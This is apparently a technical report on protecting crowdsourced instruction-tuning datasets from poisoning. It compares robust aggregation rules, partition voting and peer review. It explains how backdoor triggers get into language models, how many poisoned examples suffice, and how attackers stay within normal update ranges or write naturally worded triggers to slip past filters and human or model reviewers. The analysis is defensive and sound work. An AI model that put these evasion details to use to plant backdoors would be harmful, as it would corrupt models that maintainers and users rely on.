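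The proof divides the n contributors into three groups. Two groups of f people each strongly favour parameter values that are far apart, and the remaining n − 2f people have only a faint preference. Either of the first two groups might be the malicious one. If the remaining contributors' preferences are weak enough, they can't determine the outcome, and the method's result can be arbitrarily far from what the honest contributors wanted.

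Much of a community dataset covers topics that only a few contributors have written about. Most contributors have written nothing about medicines, for example, so attackers need to match only the number who have.

In the extreme case, every honest contributor writes about something different, and their gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another. The average of N such gradients has only 1/√N of their length, and B² equals N − 1. With 999 honest contributors and one malicious one, the breakdown point is exactly 1/1,000, so the method can't guarantee anything against even that one person, because nobody else's examples bear on what the attacker wrote. Real contributors overlap more than this, but a maintainer of a broad instruction dataset has no reason to expect a B as small as 1.

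Existing rules don't reach the theoretical limit. Allouah and colleagues' convergence proof requires κB² < 1. Combining that condition with the trimmed mean's coefficient gives the following numbers for 1,000 contributors.

| B | Limit for any method | Covered by the trimmed mean's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 499 | 499 |
| 1 | 333 | 112 |
| 2 | 166 | 37 |
| 3 | 90 | 17 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |

For the median, whose coefficient is always above 4, the proof covers no malicious contributors at all once B reaches 0.5.

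The unavoidable error also rises steeply near the breakdown point, because it is proportional to f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 160 malicious contributors, this factor is 0.24 when B is 0 and 4 when B is 2, about seventeen times as large.

Experiments also show the drop in tolerance. Allouah and colleagues gave each of 10 honest workers pictures of a single digit and added between one and nine attackers. They tested the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and Krum, each with nearest neighbour mixing, and all four failed to converge once more than a quarter of the workers were malicious. A dataset in which each contributor sticks to one subject is closer to that setup than to a random sample.

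The formula gives the worst case over all datasets with a given B, so a particular dataset may tolerate more. B is hard to measure because its definition covers every parameter setting and includes only honest contributors. The paper could only approximate it for its digit classifier. The formula 1/(2 + B²) gives a maintainer reason to distrust any claim of tolerance near one half, but the maintainer can't easily calculate a safe number from it.

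### Rare knowledge looks like an attack

Several rules discard honest data even when nobody is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained digit classifiers on data in which half the examples came from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Classifiers trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common of the ten classes. The researchers warn against using such rules when gradients have many extreme values, and they give language tasks as a typical example.

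The same thing would happen to a minority language. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contributors write Zulu, and some parameter matters only for Zulu. The 20 propose a change of 1 and everyone else proposes roughly 0. The plain average is 0.02, so the model learns the language slowly. The median and a trimmed mean that drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values are both about 0, so the model learns none of it.

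That loss can also block backdoors. In Wan and colleagues' simple classifier, only texts that contain a trigger phrase change that phrase's weight. If two malicious contributors use a trigger that nobody else uses, the other 998 contributors propose exactly 0 for its weight. The median is then 0 and the backdoor never forms, whereas two contributors might be enough to plant it in ordinary training.

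Language models use the same parameters for many phrases, so honest updates vary in every parameter and attackers can hide a malicious change within that variation. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection remains. But a rule can't block every pattern that only 20 people support and still learn Zulu from 20 people. A maintainer who wants to do both has to identify the language groups in advance and apply the rule within each, where fewer attackers make a majority.

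### Small pushes add up

An attacker can also keep each update within the normal range and push in the same direction every time. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule using only the current step's updates can remove the resulting error, however long training lasts. Such rules include the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan.

Their remedy, worker momentum, averages each contributor's updates over many steps before combining them. Suppose honest updates vary by about 1 from step to step around the right value, while an attacker's updates are always 0.5 too high. The attacker looks normal in any single step, but averaging over 100 independent steps shrinks the honest variation to about 0.1, so the attacker's 0.5 stands out.

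This helps a community dataset less than the example suggests, because the full benefit requires the variation to come from fresh random samples. A volunteer has only about 50 examples, and training reuses them, so averaging removes the noise from choosing a batch but not the lasting differences between contributors.

The method also assumes that the same contributors are malicious throughout training. If the malicious group changes between steps, the impossibility result applies to every method, including those that use past updates. Fixed text from fixed accounts fits this assumption better than a network of phones does, provided one person can't hold many of the accounts.

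### Large models make robust rules weaker and more expensive

The proofs for Krum ask a lot of each contributor's gradient. Blanchard and colleagues assume that

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where d is the number of parameters, σ the noise in each parameter, g the true gradient and η a factor that depends on n and f. The product √d · σ is the typical error of one contributor's whole gradient. With 1,000 contributors, 10 of them malicious, η is about 47, so each honest gradient has to be accurate to within about 2 per cent of the true gradient's length.

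Averaging gradients over more examples divides the noise by the square root of the number of examples. If the noise in a single example's gradient were only as large as the true gradient, each contributor would need about 2,200 examples to meet the condition, but the average contributor has 50.

The robustness coefficient doesn't show this dependence on d because it measures error against the total variance over all parameters, which also grows with d. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, comparing error with the variance in the single direction where honest updates vary most. By that measure, the possible error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median grows with √d. For example, suppose honest updates vary independently in each of a billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 1. Attackers who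 shift every parameter by 0.1 look normal in each one, but their total shift is more than 3,000 times the standard deviation in any single direction.

Such a coordinated shift adds variance in the direction of the attack, so a filter can find the direction in which updates vary most, drop the updates that lie far out along it, and repeat. Earlier filters of this kind took time proportional to at least d², which is too slow for large models. Lee and colleagues reduced this to roughly n × d and proved an error bound that doesn't grow with d. The proof holds when fewer than 1/12 of contributors are malicious, or at most 83 out of 1,000, and their tests went up to 20 per cent. They acknowledge that an attack that barely shifts each update could still succeed.

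Computing a separate gradient for each contributor takes a lot of memory. A full gradient for a model with eight billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so gradients for 1,000 contributors take 16 terabytes at every step. Krum also compares every pair of contributors, which means nearly 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 people. The median and trimmed mean avoid these comparisons but still require every contributor's value for each parameter.

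Training only a small set of added parameters, known as an adapter, makes this manageable. With 20 million trainable parameters, 1,000 gradients fit in 40 gigabytes, and √d falls from about 89,000 to about 4,500.

The maintainer still faces a trade-off between noise and speed. With batches of 128 examples, ordinary fine-tuning makes about 390 updates in one pass through the example dataset. If each contributor's gradient uses all 50 of that person's examples, a full pass yields only one update. Using one random example per contributor gives about 50 updates per pass, but each gradient is about seven times as noisy, which makes malicious gradients harder to distinguish from honest ones.

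Treating several contributors as one worker reduces noise and computation, but each malicious contributor can then spoil a whole group. Wang and colleagues note that averaging updates in random pairs can lower the breakdown point from one half to one quarter, because in the worst case every attacker lands in a different pair. With 1,000 contributors in 500 pairs, a median could withstand 249 attackers instead of 499.

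### Separate models that vote

Partitioning takes this grouping further by never combining the updates. In 2020 Levine and Feizi proposed deep partition aggregation for classifiers. It splits the training data into groups that don't overlap, trains a model on each, and gives the answer that most models choose. If the maintainer keeps all of a contributor's examples in one group, that person can affect only one vote.

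Suppose the example dataset's 1,000 contributors form 50 groups of 20. On some input, 40 models give answer A and 10 give answer B. Each corrupted model that switches from A to B narrows the gap by two votes. After 14 switches, A still wins 26 to 24, but a fifteenth makes it a tie. Since each malicious contributor can corrupt at most one group, A wins despite any 14 malicious contributors.

In general, if the leading answer has N₁ votes and the runner-up N₂, the answer survives

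(N₁ − N₂ − 1) / 2

corrupted groups, rounded down, if a tie counts as a loss. The proof makes no assumption about what the attackers write, how similar the honest contributors are or how many parameters the models have. It also covers inputs that contain a trigger, which limits on average error do not. If 14 contributors plant the same backdoor in 14 models, an input with the trigger still gets the right answer as long as the clean models would have voted for it by at least 40 to 10.

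The busiest contributor also loses most of their influence, even though none of their data is discarded. All 2,500 of their examples go into one group, where they may well dominate, but the model trained on that group casts only one of the 50 votes.

A larger number of groups tolerates more attackers but leaves each model with less data.

| Groups | Contributors in each | Average examples per model | Malicious contributors survived, 80–20 vote | Malicious contributors survived, unanimous vote |
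|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 2,500 | 5 | 9 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 14 | 24 |
| 200 | 5 | 250 | 59 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50 | 299 | 499 |

The last rows look better than they are, because models trained on so little data would probably disagree more often, and a narrow vote guarantees little. A pretrained model already knows a good deal, so 1,000 examples may be enough to teach it a general style of answering. But if only three contributors wrote about a rare fact, at most three of the 50 models would see it, and the rest would outvote them. Partitioning can therefore lose minority knowledge, as the median can.

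Attackers may need more people than the guarantee implies. If a backdoor takes 100 poisoned examples regardless of the amount of clean data, overturning a unanimous vote among 50 models would take 25 corrupted models with 100 poisoned examples each. Those 2,500 examples would require 50 average accounts, placed two to a group. An attacker can't arrange that placement if the maintainer assigns groups at random after submissions close. But under the equation of Souly and colleagues, a backdoor in a training set of 1,000 needs only about 30 poisoned examples, which one average account could supply, so it is safer to rely on the guaranteed tolerance of 24 malicious accounts.

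Later versions of the method are designed to tolerate more corruption with the same data. One lets the groups overlap in a controlled way, so that each model trains on more examples. Another adds a run-off between the top two answers. If three answers get 20, 16 and 14 votes, the original method survives only one corrupted group. The run-off also counts how the 14 models that chose the third answer rank the other two, and they may strongly favor the first.

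Training 50 models, each on a fiftieth of the data, takes about as much computation as training one model on all of it. Answering questions takes 50 times as much, because every model has to respond. Adapters save storage, because all 50 can share one base model, but they save little of the computation needed to answer. The guarantee applies only when the models vote, so someone who downloads the dataset and trains one ordinary model on it gets no protection.

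### Free text is hard to vote on

Voting works when many models can give exactly the same answer, as in classification. But fifty honest models asked to explain a tax rule may write fifty different correct explanations, each with one vote. A single corrupted model can then decide the outcome, and two can win outright by submitting identical text.

The models could instead vote on one token at a time, each continuing from the text chosen so far, but differences in wording would then split the vote. If 18 models choose "The" as the first word, 16 choose "You" and 16 choose "Under", the lead is two votes and one corrupted model can produce a tie. Most of these narrow votes are harmless because the sentence can begin in any of the three ways. However, the guarantee does not distinguish a harmless choice of words from a choice between "Sorry" and "Sure" at the start of a reply to a dangerous request.

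The risk grows with the length of the answer. If each token independently has a 99 per cent chance of winning by a safe margin, an answer of 200 tokens has only a 13 per cent chance of being safe throughout. Once the attackers succeed in diverting the answer, the honest models also continue from text that the attackers influenced.

Averaging the models' probabilities avoids some of the arbitrariness of narrow votes. It also limits each model's influence, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. A plain average of gradients has no such limit, so it fails when one contributor sends an extreme value such as −20. With 50 models, two corrupted ones can change the average probability of any token by at most 4 percentage points. If the clean models give a harmful first word a probability of 1 per cent, the attackers can raise it to about 5 per cent at most. However, this limit applies to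 each token separately, and a user can ask the same question many times.

The 50 models could use an ordinary vote for decisions with few options, such as whether to refuse a request. If they vote 40 to 10, the 14-contributor guarantee applies to that decision. If they vote to comply, the maintainer still needs an answer, and a model chosen to write it may be corrupted. The maintainer could instead collect all 50 answers and choose the one most similar to the others, much as Krum chooses among updates, but the protection then depends on a measure of similarity that attackers can't exploit. An answer that matches the honest ones except for one wrong dose would look very similar to them.

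## Whether robust aggregation protects instruction tuning

The guarantees for robust aggregation rules hold even against attackers who send arbitrary updates, but volunteers can submit only text. If this limit makes attackers much weaker, a dataset may tolerate more of them than the guarantees cover, or may not need a robust rule at all. Theoretical results on how much the limit weakens attackers seem to conflict, and researchers have run only a few experiments on language models.

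### Turning false gradients into false data

The equivalence that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved between false data and false gradients applies to a system that fits a local model θ_n to each user n and ties all of these models to a shared model ρ. Training minimises

Σ L_n(θ_n, D_n) + λ Σ ‖ρ − θ_n‖²,

where L_n is the error of user n's model on that user's data D_n, and λ sets how strongly the local models and the shared model pull on each other. The best shared model is the average of the local ones.

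One user can control this average, just as one Byzantine worker can control an average of gradients. If nine honest users have so much data that their local models keep some parameter at 1, a tenth user can make that parameter −5 in the shared model by making it −59 in their local model.

The proof shows how to get such a model by submitting data. A false gradient that settles to a steady value pulls on the shared model just as some fixed local model would. The attacker works out which local model that is, makes up questions, answers them as that model would, and submits the results. Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that the system can recover any user's preferred model from enough of that user's data, so it will learn −59 from the attacker as faithfully as it learns 1 from everyone else. The attack depends on this property, which honest users also want.

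In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each. One attacker added 2,000 invented images and got the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. These images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack with valid images needed much more data. In theory, an attacker can manipulate a linear regression model with a single data point, but with many users that point has to be so extreme that a basic check could flag it. With ordinary-looking points, the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. For 1,000 users, that is on the order of a million points, far more than any sensible cap would allow.

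Large language models lack convex losses, and they also break the assumption that each user has a single preferred model for the system to recover, because different parameter values can produce the same behaviour (swapping two neurons changes nothing, for example). Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory still applies when someone trains only a network's last layer, provided the attacker can produce an input with any desired internal representation. That would be hard for an attacker who can only write sentences, and instruction tuning usually changes layers throughout the model.

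Changing the penalty from ‖ρ − θ_n‖² to ‖ρ − θ_n‖ caps each user's pull on the shared model at λ, however extreme their local model is, much as the geometric median does. The gradient attack that had taken over the digit classifier failed against this version. Robust averaging therefore helped in this setting, while restricting attackers to supplying data did not.

Because of the equivalence, a limit from Byzantine theory also applies here. With F malicious users out of N, no method can guarantee that the shared model is closer to the honest average than F/(N − F) times the greatest distance between two honest users' preferred models. For 100 malicious contributors out of 1,000, the limit is 11 per cent of that greatest distance, and collecting more data from each person does not reduce the limit.

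### Why false data can still do less damage

Boudou and colleagues note that this equivalence covers ordinary training, in which the server averages what it receives. They find that, with a robust rule, data attacks harm generalisation less. They measure this by stability, which is the most that a finished model's loss on any input can change when one honest example is replaced. The average gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data cannot exceed this maximum change.

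For convex losses, f attackers out of n who can only corrupt data worsen stability in proportion to f/(n − f). Attackers who can send arbitrary updates worsen it by at least √(f/(n − 2f)) on the same scale, if they make up a third or more of the participants. Ignoring constants, 400 malicious contributors out of 1,000 give 0.67 for corrupted data and 1.41 for arbitrary updates, while 490 give about 1 and 5. Ten contributors who corrupt data give only 0.01. Nobody has proved how much worse arbitrary updates would be at that share, although they did more harm than corrupted data in simulations with as few as one attacker among 15 participants.

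The gap exists because a Byzantine participant can watch the training and switch to a completely different message when one honest example changes. Someone who submits data must commit to it before training, and the loss function limits the gradients that data can produce. Boudou and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that each participant's updates come from the data they committed to. A community dataset doesn't need these proofs because the maintainer computes every gradient.

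This advantage applies only to generalisation. Earlier work found similar guarantees against both kinds of attack for how well training fits the honest contributors' data. A maintainer therefore can't assume that limiting attackers to submitting text removes the error caused by disagreement among honest contributors.

### The case for the plain average

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, go further and argue that a robust rule can be worse than none. Their attackers change only the labels of their examples. For a simple classifier, the gradient of one example for class k is

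(p_k − y_k) · a,

where a is the input, p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, and y_k is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. A false label changes only the bracket, which always stays between −1 and 1. The attacker therefore can't send anything like −59 unless the input itself is that large.

Let A be the greatest distance between a malicious gradient and the honest average, and ξ the greatest distance between an honest gradient and that average. If a share δ of participants is malicious, they can shift the plain average by at most δA. Peng and colleagues prove that when honest participants differ so much that ξ is about as large as A, no method can beat the plain average by more than a constant factor without knowing who the attackers are. The table applies these results to the example dataset. Error is the squared length of the average honest gradient after long training,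 in units of ξ² and with constant factors omitted.

| Rule | Error | 10 malicious | 100 malicious | 400 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With few attackers, the plain average and the trimmed mean perform almost the same. The plain average performs much better only when there are many attackers, a situation most maintainers would consider hopeless anyway.

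Peng and colleagues compared plain averaging with robust aggregation rules on image classifiers trained by ten workers, one of which flipped labels. When every worker had a random sample of the images, the simplest classifier was noticeably less accurate with the plain average than with the robust rules. When each worker had images of only one class, the plain average was the most accurate, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

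These results seem to contradict the attack that moved a shared model anywhere by submitting data because the two papers let the attacker submit different things. Farhadkhani and colleagues allow invented inputs of any size, in any quantity, while Peng and colleagues allow only false labels and give every worker the same number of examples. A volunteer falls between the two, since they can write both the prompt and the answer but are limited to ordinary text and, in a well-run project, to a quota. Caps and equal weighting therefore provide some of the protection of a robust rule, because they limit how far one person can pull the average.

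However, the argument for the plain average is about overall error, which a backdoor barely affects. Experiments are needed to determine whether a robust rule would stop a backdoor.

### The direct test on instruction tuning

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. In federated learning, participants called clients keep their own data and send a server only model updates. Ten clients fine-tuned adapters for two older models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, on trivia questions. The attackers controlled none of the clients. Like volunteers, they could only supply text, which honest clients then collected. The trigger was either the word "Firstly" or a rare string of letters.

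| Location of the poisoned examples | Share of all data | Attack success rate without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the data at 1 client | 1% | below 1% |
| 10% of the data at 4 clients | 4% | above 60% |
| 2% of the data at all 10 clients | 2% | above 70% |
| 10% of the data at all 10 clients | 10% | 93–99.5% |

Poisoning 2 per cent of every client's data worked at least as well as poisoning 10 per cent at four clients, even with half as many poisoned examples. Zhao and colleagues explain that the backdoor's contributions to different clients' updates point in the same direction and add up. That explains why more poison helps, but not why fewer poisoned examples worked as well when spread across all clients. One possible reason is that each client made a full pass through its own data before the server averaged the updates. A client with a lot of poison may learn the backdoor early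 in that pass, so its remaining poisoned examples add little.

Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data, but both failed once more than half did. FreqFed breaks each update into frequency components and checks for suspicious patterns. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only 1 or 2 percentage points. With FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a rule such as the median, the attack success rate rose even when affected clients were in the minority.

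The success of Krum and FreqFed agrees with the theory, which allows tolerance close to one half when honest participants have similar data. Here every client had a random sample of the same questions, so honest updates should have been similar. With ten clients, the smallest possible attack also involved one client, or 10 per cent of the total. The experiment gives no direct evidence about ten malicious people among a thousand volunteers who write about different things.

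Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the combined update pointed towards the backdoor during training. The signal rose quickly, peaked and then faded, because a model that has learned the backdoor makes few errors on the poisoned examples and so gets little gradient from them. Late in training, clean and affected clients send nearly the same updates, so a maintainer who only starts comparing them then could miss a backdoor the model has already learned.

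### Grouping contributors can hide the poison

A client in this experiment collects text from many people, so it corresponds to a group of contributors in a community dataset. The protection therefore depends heavily on how the maintainer forms the groups. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contributors are malicious and supply 1,000 poisoned examples, 2 per cent of the example dataset. If the maintainer divides the contributors at random into ten groups of 100, each group gets two attackers on average, and about nine of the ten groups contain at least one. A rule that compares groups then has almost no clean ones to rely on. If the maintainer instead treats each contributor as a separate worker, only 2 per cent of the workers are malicious.

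In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested robust aggregation rules with poisoned examples making up 10 per cent of the data at each of 25 clients. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FreqFed each left the attack success rate above 90 per cent in 12 or 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack, compared with 13 when there was no defence. This is unsurprising, because a rule that filters out unusual updates has nothing to remove when every update reflects the same mixture of good and bad data.

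In one exception, these four rules cut the success rate of a trigger based on biblical style from 99 per cent without a defence to between 8 and 20 per cent. This happened on only one dataset, and the same trigger usually succeeded despite the rules on the others, so the exception is no reason to trust them. A filter that screened individual examples instead of whole clients stopped all 16 attacks. A maintainer who lacks the resources to compute separate gradients for every contributor may therefore do better to screen examples.

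### When honest contributors differ

FreqFed did much worse in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave clients different mixtures of data. The study also used ten clients and models with seven billion parameters, and up to four clients were malicious. Attacks that made Llama-2 respond negatively after a trigger succeeded 44 to 92 per cent of the time with plain averaging, 53 to 94 per cent with FreqFed and 47 to 91 per cent with a method based on the geometric median. FLAME, another defence that groups similar updates, did no better.

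FLAME and FreqFed each caught fewer than a quarter of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded about half of the honest ones. Excluding that many honest clients can strengthen a backdoor, because the attackers then make up a larger share of those who remain. These results most likely differ from the trivia experiment's because honest updates varied more here, though the attackers also enlarged their updates by 20 per cent, which a volunteer can't do.

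Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients' updates were more alike than honest clients' updates, because the malicious clients all trained towards the same backdoor. Their method, FedGraph, links clients whose updates point in nearly the same direction, then excludes clients with unusual positions in the resulting network. On average, it excluded 95.5 per cent of malicious clients and 2.3 per cent of honest ones. When the clients' data differed very strongly, those figures were 85 per cent and 5 per cent.

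The quality of the trained models makes these figures hard to trust. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a competent model of this size would normally score well below 100. Chen and colleagues report more than 250,000 for plain averaging and 353 for FedGraph. Models with scores that high may hardly have been producing normal text, and an attack can fail just because the model is broken. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for one defence, which added heavy random noise to the updates and reduced every attack's success rate to zero, but made the model write nonsense.

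Robust rules have a better record when the attackers only want to reduce accuracy. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which 16 clients used a trimmed mean to fine-tune RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to recognise sentiment. Increasing the number of Byzantine clients from two to four made a negligible difference, but six caused a noticeable loss of accuracy. Contributors who could only submit text would probably have done less damage than these attackers, but classifying film reviews is a much narrower task than following instructions.

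Robust aggregation rules have given good results when clients hold nearly identical data. Volunteers' data vary much more, so the maintainer of a broad instruction dataset should not count on such a rule to stop a backdoor.

### The cost to honest minorities

Robust rules can also discard the work of honest contributors whose data are unusual. The median can leave a rare language out of a model, and in the hospital study it nearly excluded one centre's patients. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports Touat and colleagues' finding that standard robust methods may filter out honest participants with statistically rare data, particularly members of minority groups. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which participants with rare data have little influence on the model and it continues to serve them badly. Such volunteers may well stop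 contributing.

Minority views on disputed questions are at risk in the same way, and an attacker can pose as a dissenter. A better aggregation rule can't fully solve this problem if it uses only the updates, because updates from 20 attackers with a secret trigger can look just like updates from 20 Zulu writers.

With nearest neighbour mixing, a small group keeps some influence only if it outnumbers the attackers the maintainer plans for, so planning for more attackers means losing larger groups. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 contributors write Zulu and push some parameter by 1, while everyone else leaves it at 0. If the maintainer plans for 10 attackers, each contributor's update is replaced by the average of the 990 nearest updates. For someone who doesn't write Zulu, those are the 980 zeros and ten of the Zulu updates, which average about 0.01. The median is then about 0.01 instead of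 0, half of what a plain average would give. If the maintainer plans for 20 attackers, the average covers only the 980 zeros, and the Zulu updates again have no effect on the median.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) discusses several remedies, including bucketing, which averages contributions within random groups before aggregating them. With 20 groups of 50, a typical group has one Zulu writer, so the median of the group averages is usually 0.02 and the language keeps its full weight. But ten attackers, each in a different group, can then affect half the groups.

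Ergisi and colleagues' method gives each update two scores, one for being close to the others and one for not being suspiciously similar to its nearest neighbours. It outperformed other rules on image data with up to 100 clients, 30 per cent of them malicious. However, it assumes a number of attackers and always gives zero weight to that many of the lowest scorers, even if everyone is honest. Twenty Zulu writers with similar updates could score low on both measures. FedGraph carries a similar risk, because it keeps only a cluster that contains more than half the clients.

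Other researchers let each participant keep a personal model, so that unusual data still benefit the person who supplied them. *FedAA* (2024) reports that two such methods collapsed when more than 20 per cent of clients were malicious and reversed the direction of their updates. A volunteer who only supplies data can't reverse updates directly, but personal models are little use to a project that wants to release one dataset for everybody. In a demonstration with two clients and artificial data, the error-reweighting method in *FedTilt* (2025) treated participants and classes evenly while suppressing outliers. That test is too small and simple to show whether the method would distinguish a rare honest example from a poisoned one.

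Applying a robust aggregation rule separately within each language protects small languages from the majority, but makes them easier to attack. Ten attackers are 1 per cent of the example dataset, but if they all join the 20 Zulu writers, they make up a third of that group. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, found a related weakness in networks without a central server, where participants combine only their neighbours' models. Robust rules could do worse than a weighted average when participants' data differed enough and attackers were more concentrated among some participants' neighbours than in the whole network. If the ten attackers write plausible Zulu, their gradients may look no different from those of the rest of the group, and the maintainer will need reviewers who can read Zulu.

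## Peer review and spot checks by maintainers

An aggregation rule may not be able to tell 20 attackers from 20 Zulu writers, but someone who reads Zulu might. A few maintainers can't read 50,000 examples carefully, so projects usually ask contributors to review one another's examples, and some of those reviewers may be malicious too.

### Three reviewers and a majority vote

Suppose a project sends each submission to three randomly chosen contributors and accepts it if at least two approve. Malicious reviewers approve every poisoned example and honest ones, for now, reject every one. If a fraction a of the reviewers is malicious, a poisoned example passes with probability

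3a²(1 − a) + a³,

which adds the chance of exactly two malicious reviewers to the chance of three. With 10 per cent malicious reviewers, 2.8 per cent of poisoned examples pass. With 30 per cent, 21.6 per cent do.

Adding attackers increases both the number of poisoned examples and the chance that each is approved, because attackers also review submissions. If each attacker submits 50 poisoned examples, 20 attackers among the example dataset's 1,000 contributors submit 1,000, and about one gets through. A hundred attackers submit 5,000 and get 140 through, which is enough for a simple backdoor.

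Assigning reviews at random is essential. If contributors could choose what to review, two malicious accounts could approve every poisoned example, however many honest reviewers the project had.

Honest reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss a fraction m of the poisoned examples, and a fraction a of all reviewers are malicious, a randomly chosen reviewer approves a poisoned example with probability p = a + (1 − a)m, and the example passes review with probability 3p² − 2p³. When honest reviewers miss half and only 2 per cent of reviewers are malicious, 51.5 per cent of poisoned examples pass. The 20 attackers then get about 515 examples into the dataset, compared with about one if honest reviewers missed none. Removing every malicious reviewer would lower the pass rate only to 50 per cent.

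| Poison that honest reviewers miss | Passes with no malicious reviewers | With 2% | With 10% | With 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 51.5% | 57.5% | 71.8% |
| 85% | 93.9% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 96.9% |

The rate at which reviewers miss poison therefore matters more than the share of attackers, at least while attackers are a small minority. Majority voting also amplifies individual reviewers' tendency to catch or miss poison. When three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of it, their vote lets 2.8 per cent through, but when each misses 85 per cent, it lets 94 per cent through, and a larger panel would do worse.

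A project could require all three reviewers to approve an example, rather than a majority. If 2 per cent of reviewers are malicious and honest reviewers miss half of the malicious examples, this would cut the share of malicious examples that pass from 51.5 to 13 per cent. But it would also discard more good data. If reviewers wrongly reject 10 per cent of good examples, unanimity discards 27 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent under majority voting. It also lets a single malicious reviewer block any example they review.

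All these figures hold only if reviewers make independent mistakes. Three people who read the same fluent answer with the same guidelines will probably overlook the same things. If half the poisoned examples are obvious and nobody can spot the other half, half will get through under both rules, and an attacker who knows this will submit only the kind nobody can spot.

### How much poison reviewers catch

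Reviewers catch poisoned examples much more reliably when the examples look wrong. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), human experts inspected sets of images that contained poison. They removed 91.67 per cent of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, but at most 15 per cent in the worst cases.

Telling reviewers what to look for may not help them find poisoned data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that 20 people who had learned what triggers typically look like did no better than chance at finding the one poisoned image in each group of five.

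The closest test on text comes from *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), in which 34 students tried to pick out which of five texts contained a trigger. They found one awkwardly worded trigger sentence 97 per cent of the time, but only 44 per cent of the time when its wording was natural. They found a naturally worded version of another trigger 24 per cent of the time, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. When the trigger was a topic, they did worse than guessing.

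The students had an easier task than real reviewers in one way, because they knew that one text in every five contained a trigger. A volunteer may see fifty honest examples for each poisoned one and has no particular reason to suspect any of them. But the students saw only inputs, while a reviewer also sees the answer, which can reveal the poisoning.

Language models have a similarly mixed record as reviewers. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter judge in a system where several computers train a model on answers they exchange. In one attack on text, the judge missed almost 86 per cent of the poisoned answers when it gave its verdict immediately, but only 3.75 per cent when it reasoned step by step first.

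The poison in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) was much harder to find because it consisted of ordinary, relevant questions and answers with no harmful content. The study compared three anomaly detectors with a language model that judged each pair on criteria including relevance, safety and privacy. Each method received an F1 score, which approaches 1 only when a method finds most of the poison and flags little else. The highest score was 0.378, from a detector that still missed most of the poison.

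A careful attacker will avoid anything that looks wrong, so a maintainer should plan for each reviewer to catch only a minority of the poisoned examples, perhaps one in five. This figure is a judgement based on a few studies, half of them about images. If it is roughly right, a majority vote among three honest reviewers would still let through about 90 per cent of the poisoned examples.

### Weighting reviewers by their reliability

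A project that records each reviewer's votes can give more weight to reliable reviewers. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) traces this idea to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 combined several clinicians' judgements of the same patients without knowing which clinicians were accurate.

Dawid and Skene's method alternates between judging the examples and judging the reviewers. Write ω_i for the probability that example i is good, and x_ik for reviewer k's vote on it, 1 to approve and 0 to reject. From the current values of ω, the method estimates how often reviewer k approves good examples and how often the same person rejects bad ones:

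g_k = Σ ω_i x_ik / Σ ω_i

b_k = Σ (1 − ω_i)(1 − x_ik) / Σ (1 − ω_i),

where the sums run over the examples that k reviewed. It then uses these rates to recalculate every ω_i by Bayes' rule, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose two reviewers approve an example and a third rejects it. The first two each approve 90 per cent of good examples but also 70 per cent of bad ones, while the third judges 95 per cent of both kinds correctly. These votes would occur with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.04 if the example were good and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.47 if it were bad. If good and bad examples are equally common, this one has only an 8 per cent chance of being good, even though most of the reviewers approved it.

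Karger and colleagues give each reviewer a single trust score. Reviewers vote +1 or −1, and an example's score is the sum of its votes, each multiplied by the reviewer's trust. A reviewer's trust is the sum of their votes, each multiplied by the example's score, which is calculated without that reviewer's vote. Someone who always votes against the truth ends up with negative trust, so their votes count in reverse and help.

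For large datasets, Karger and colleagues prove that the share of wrong verdicts is at most

2 exp(−ℓq / (4σ²)),

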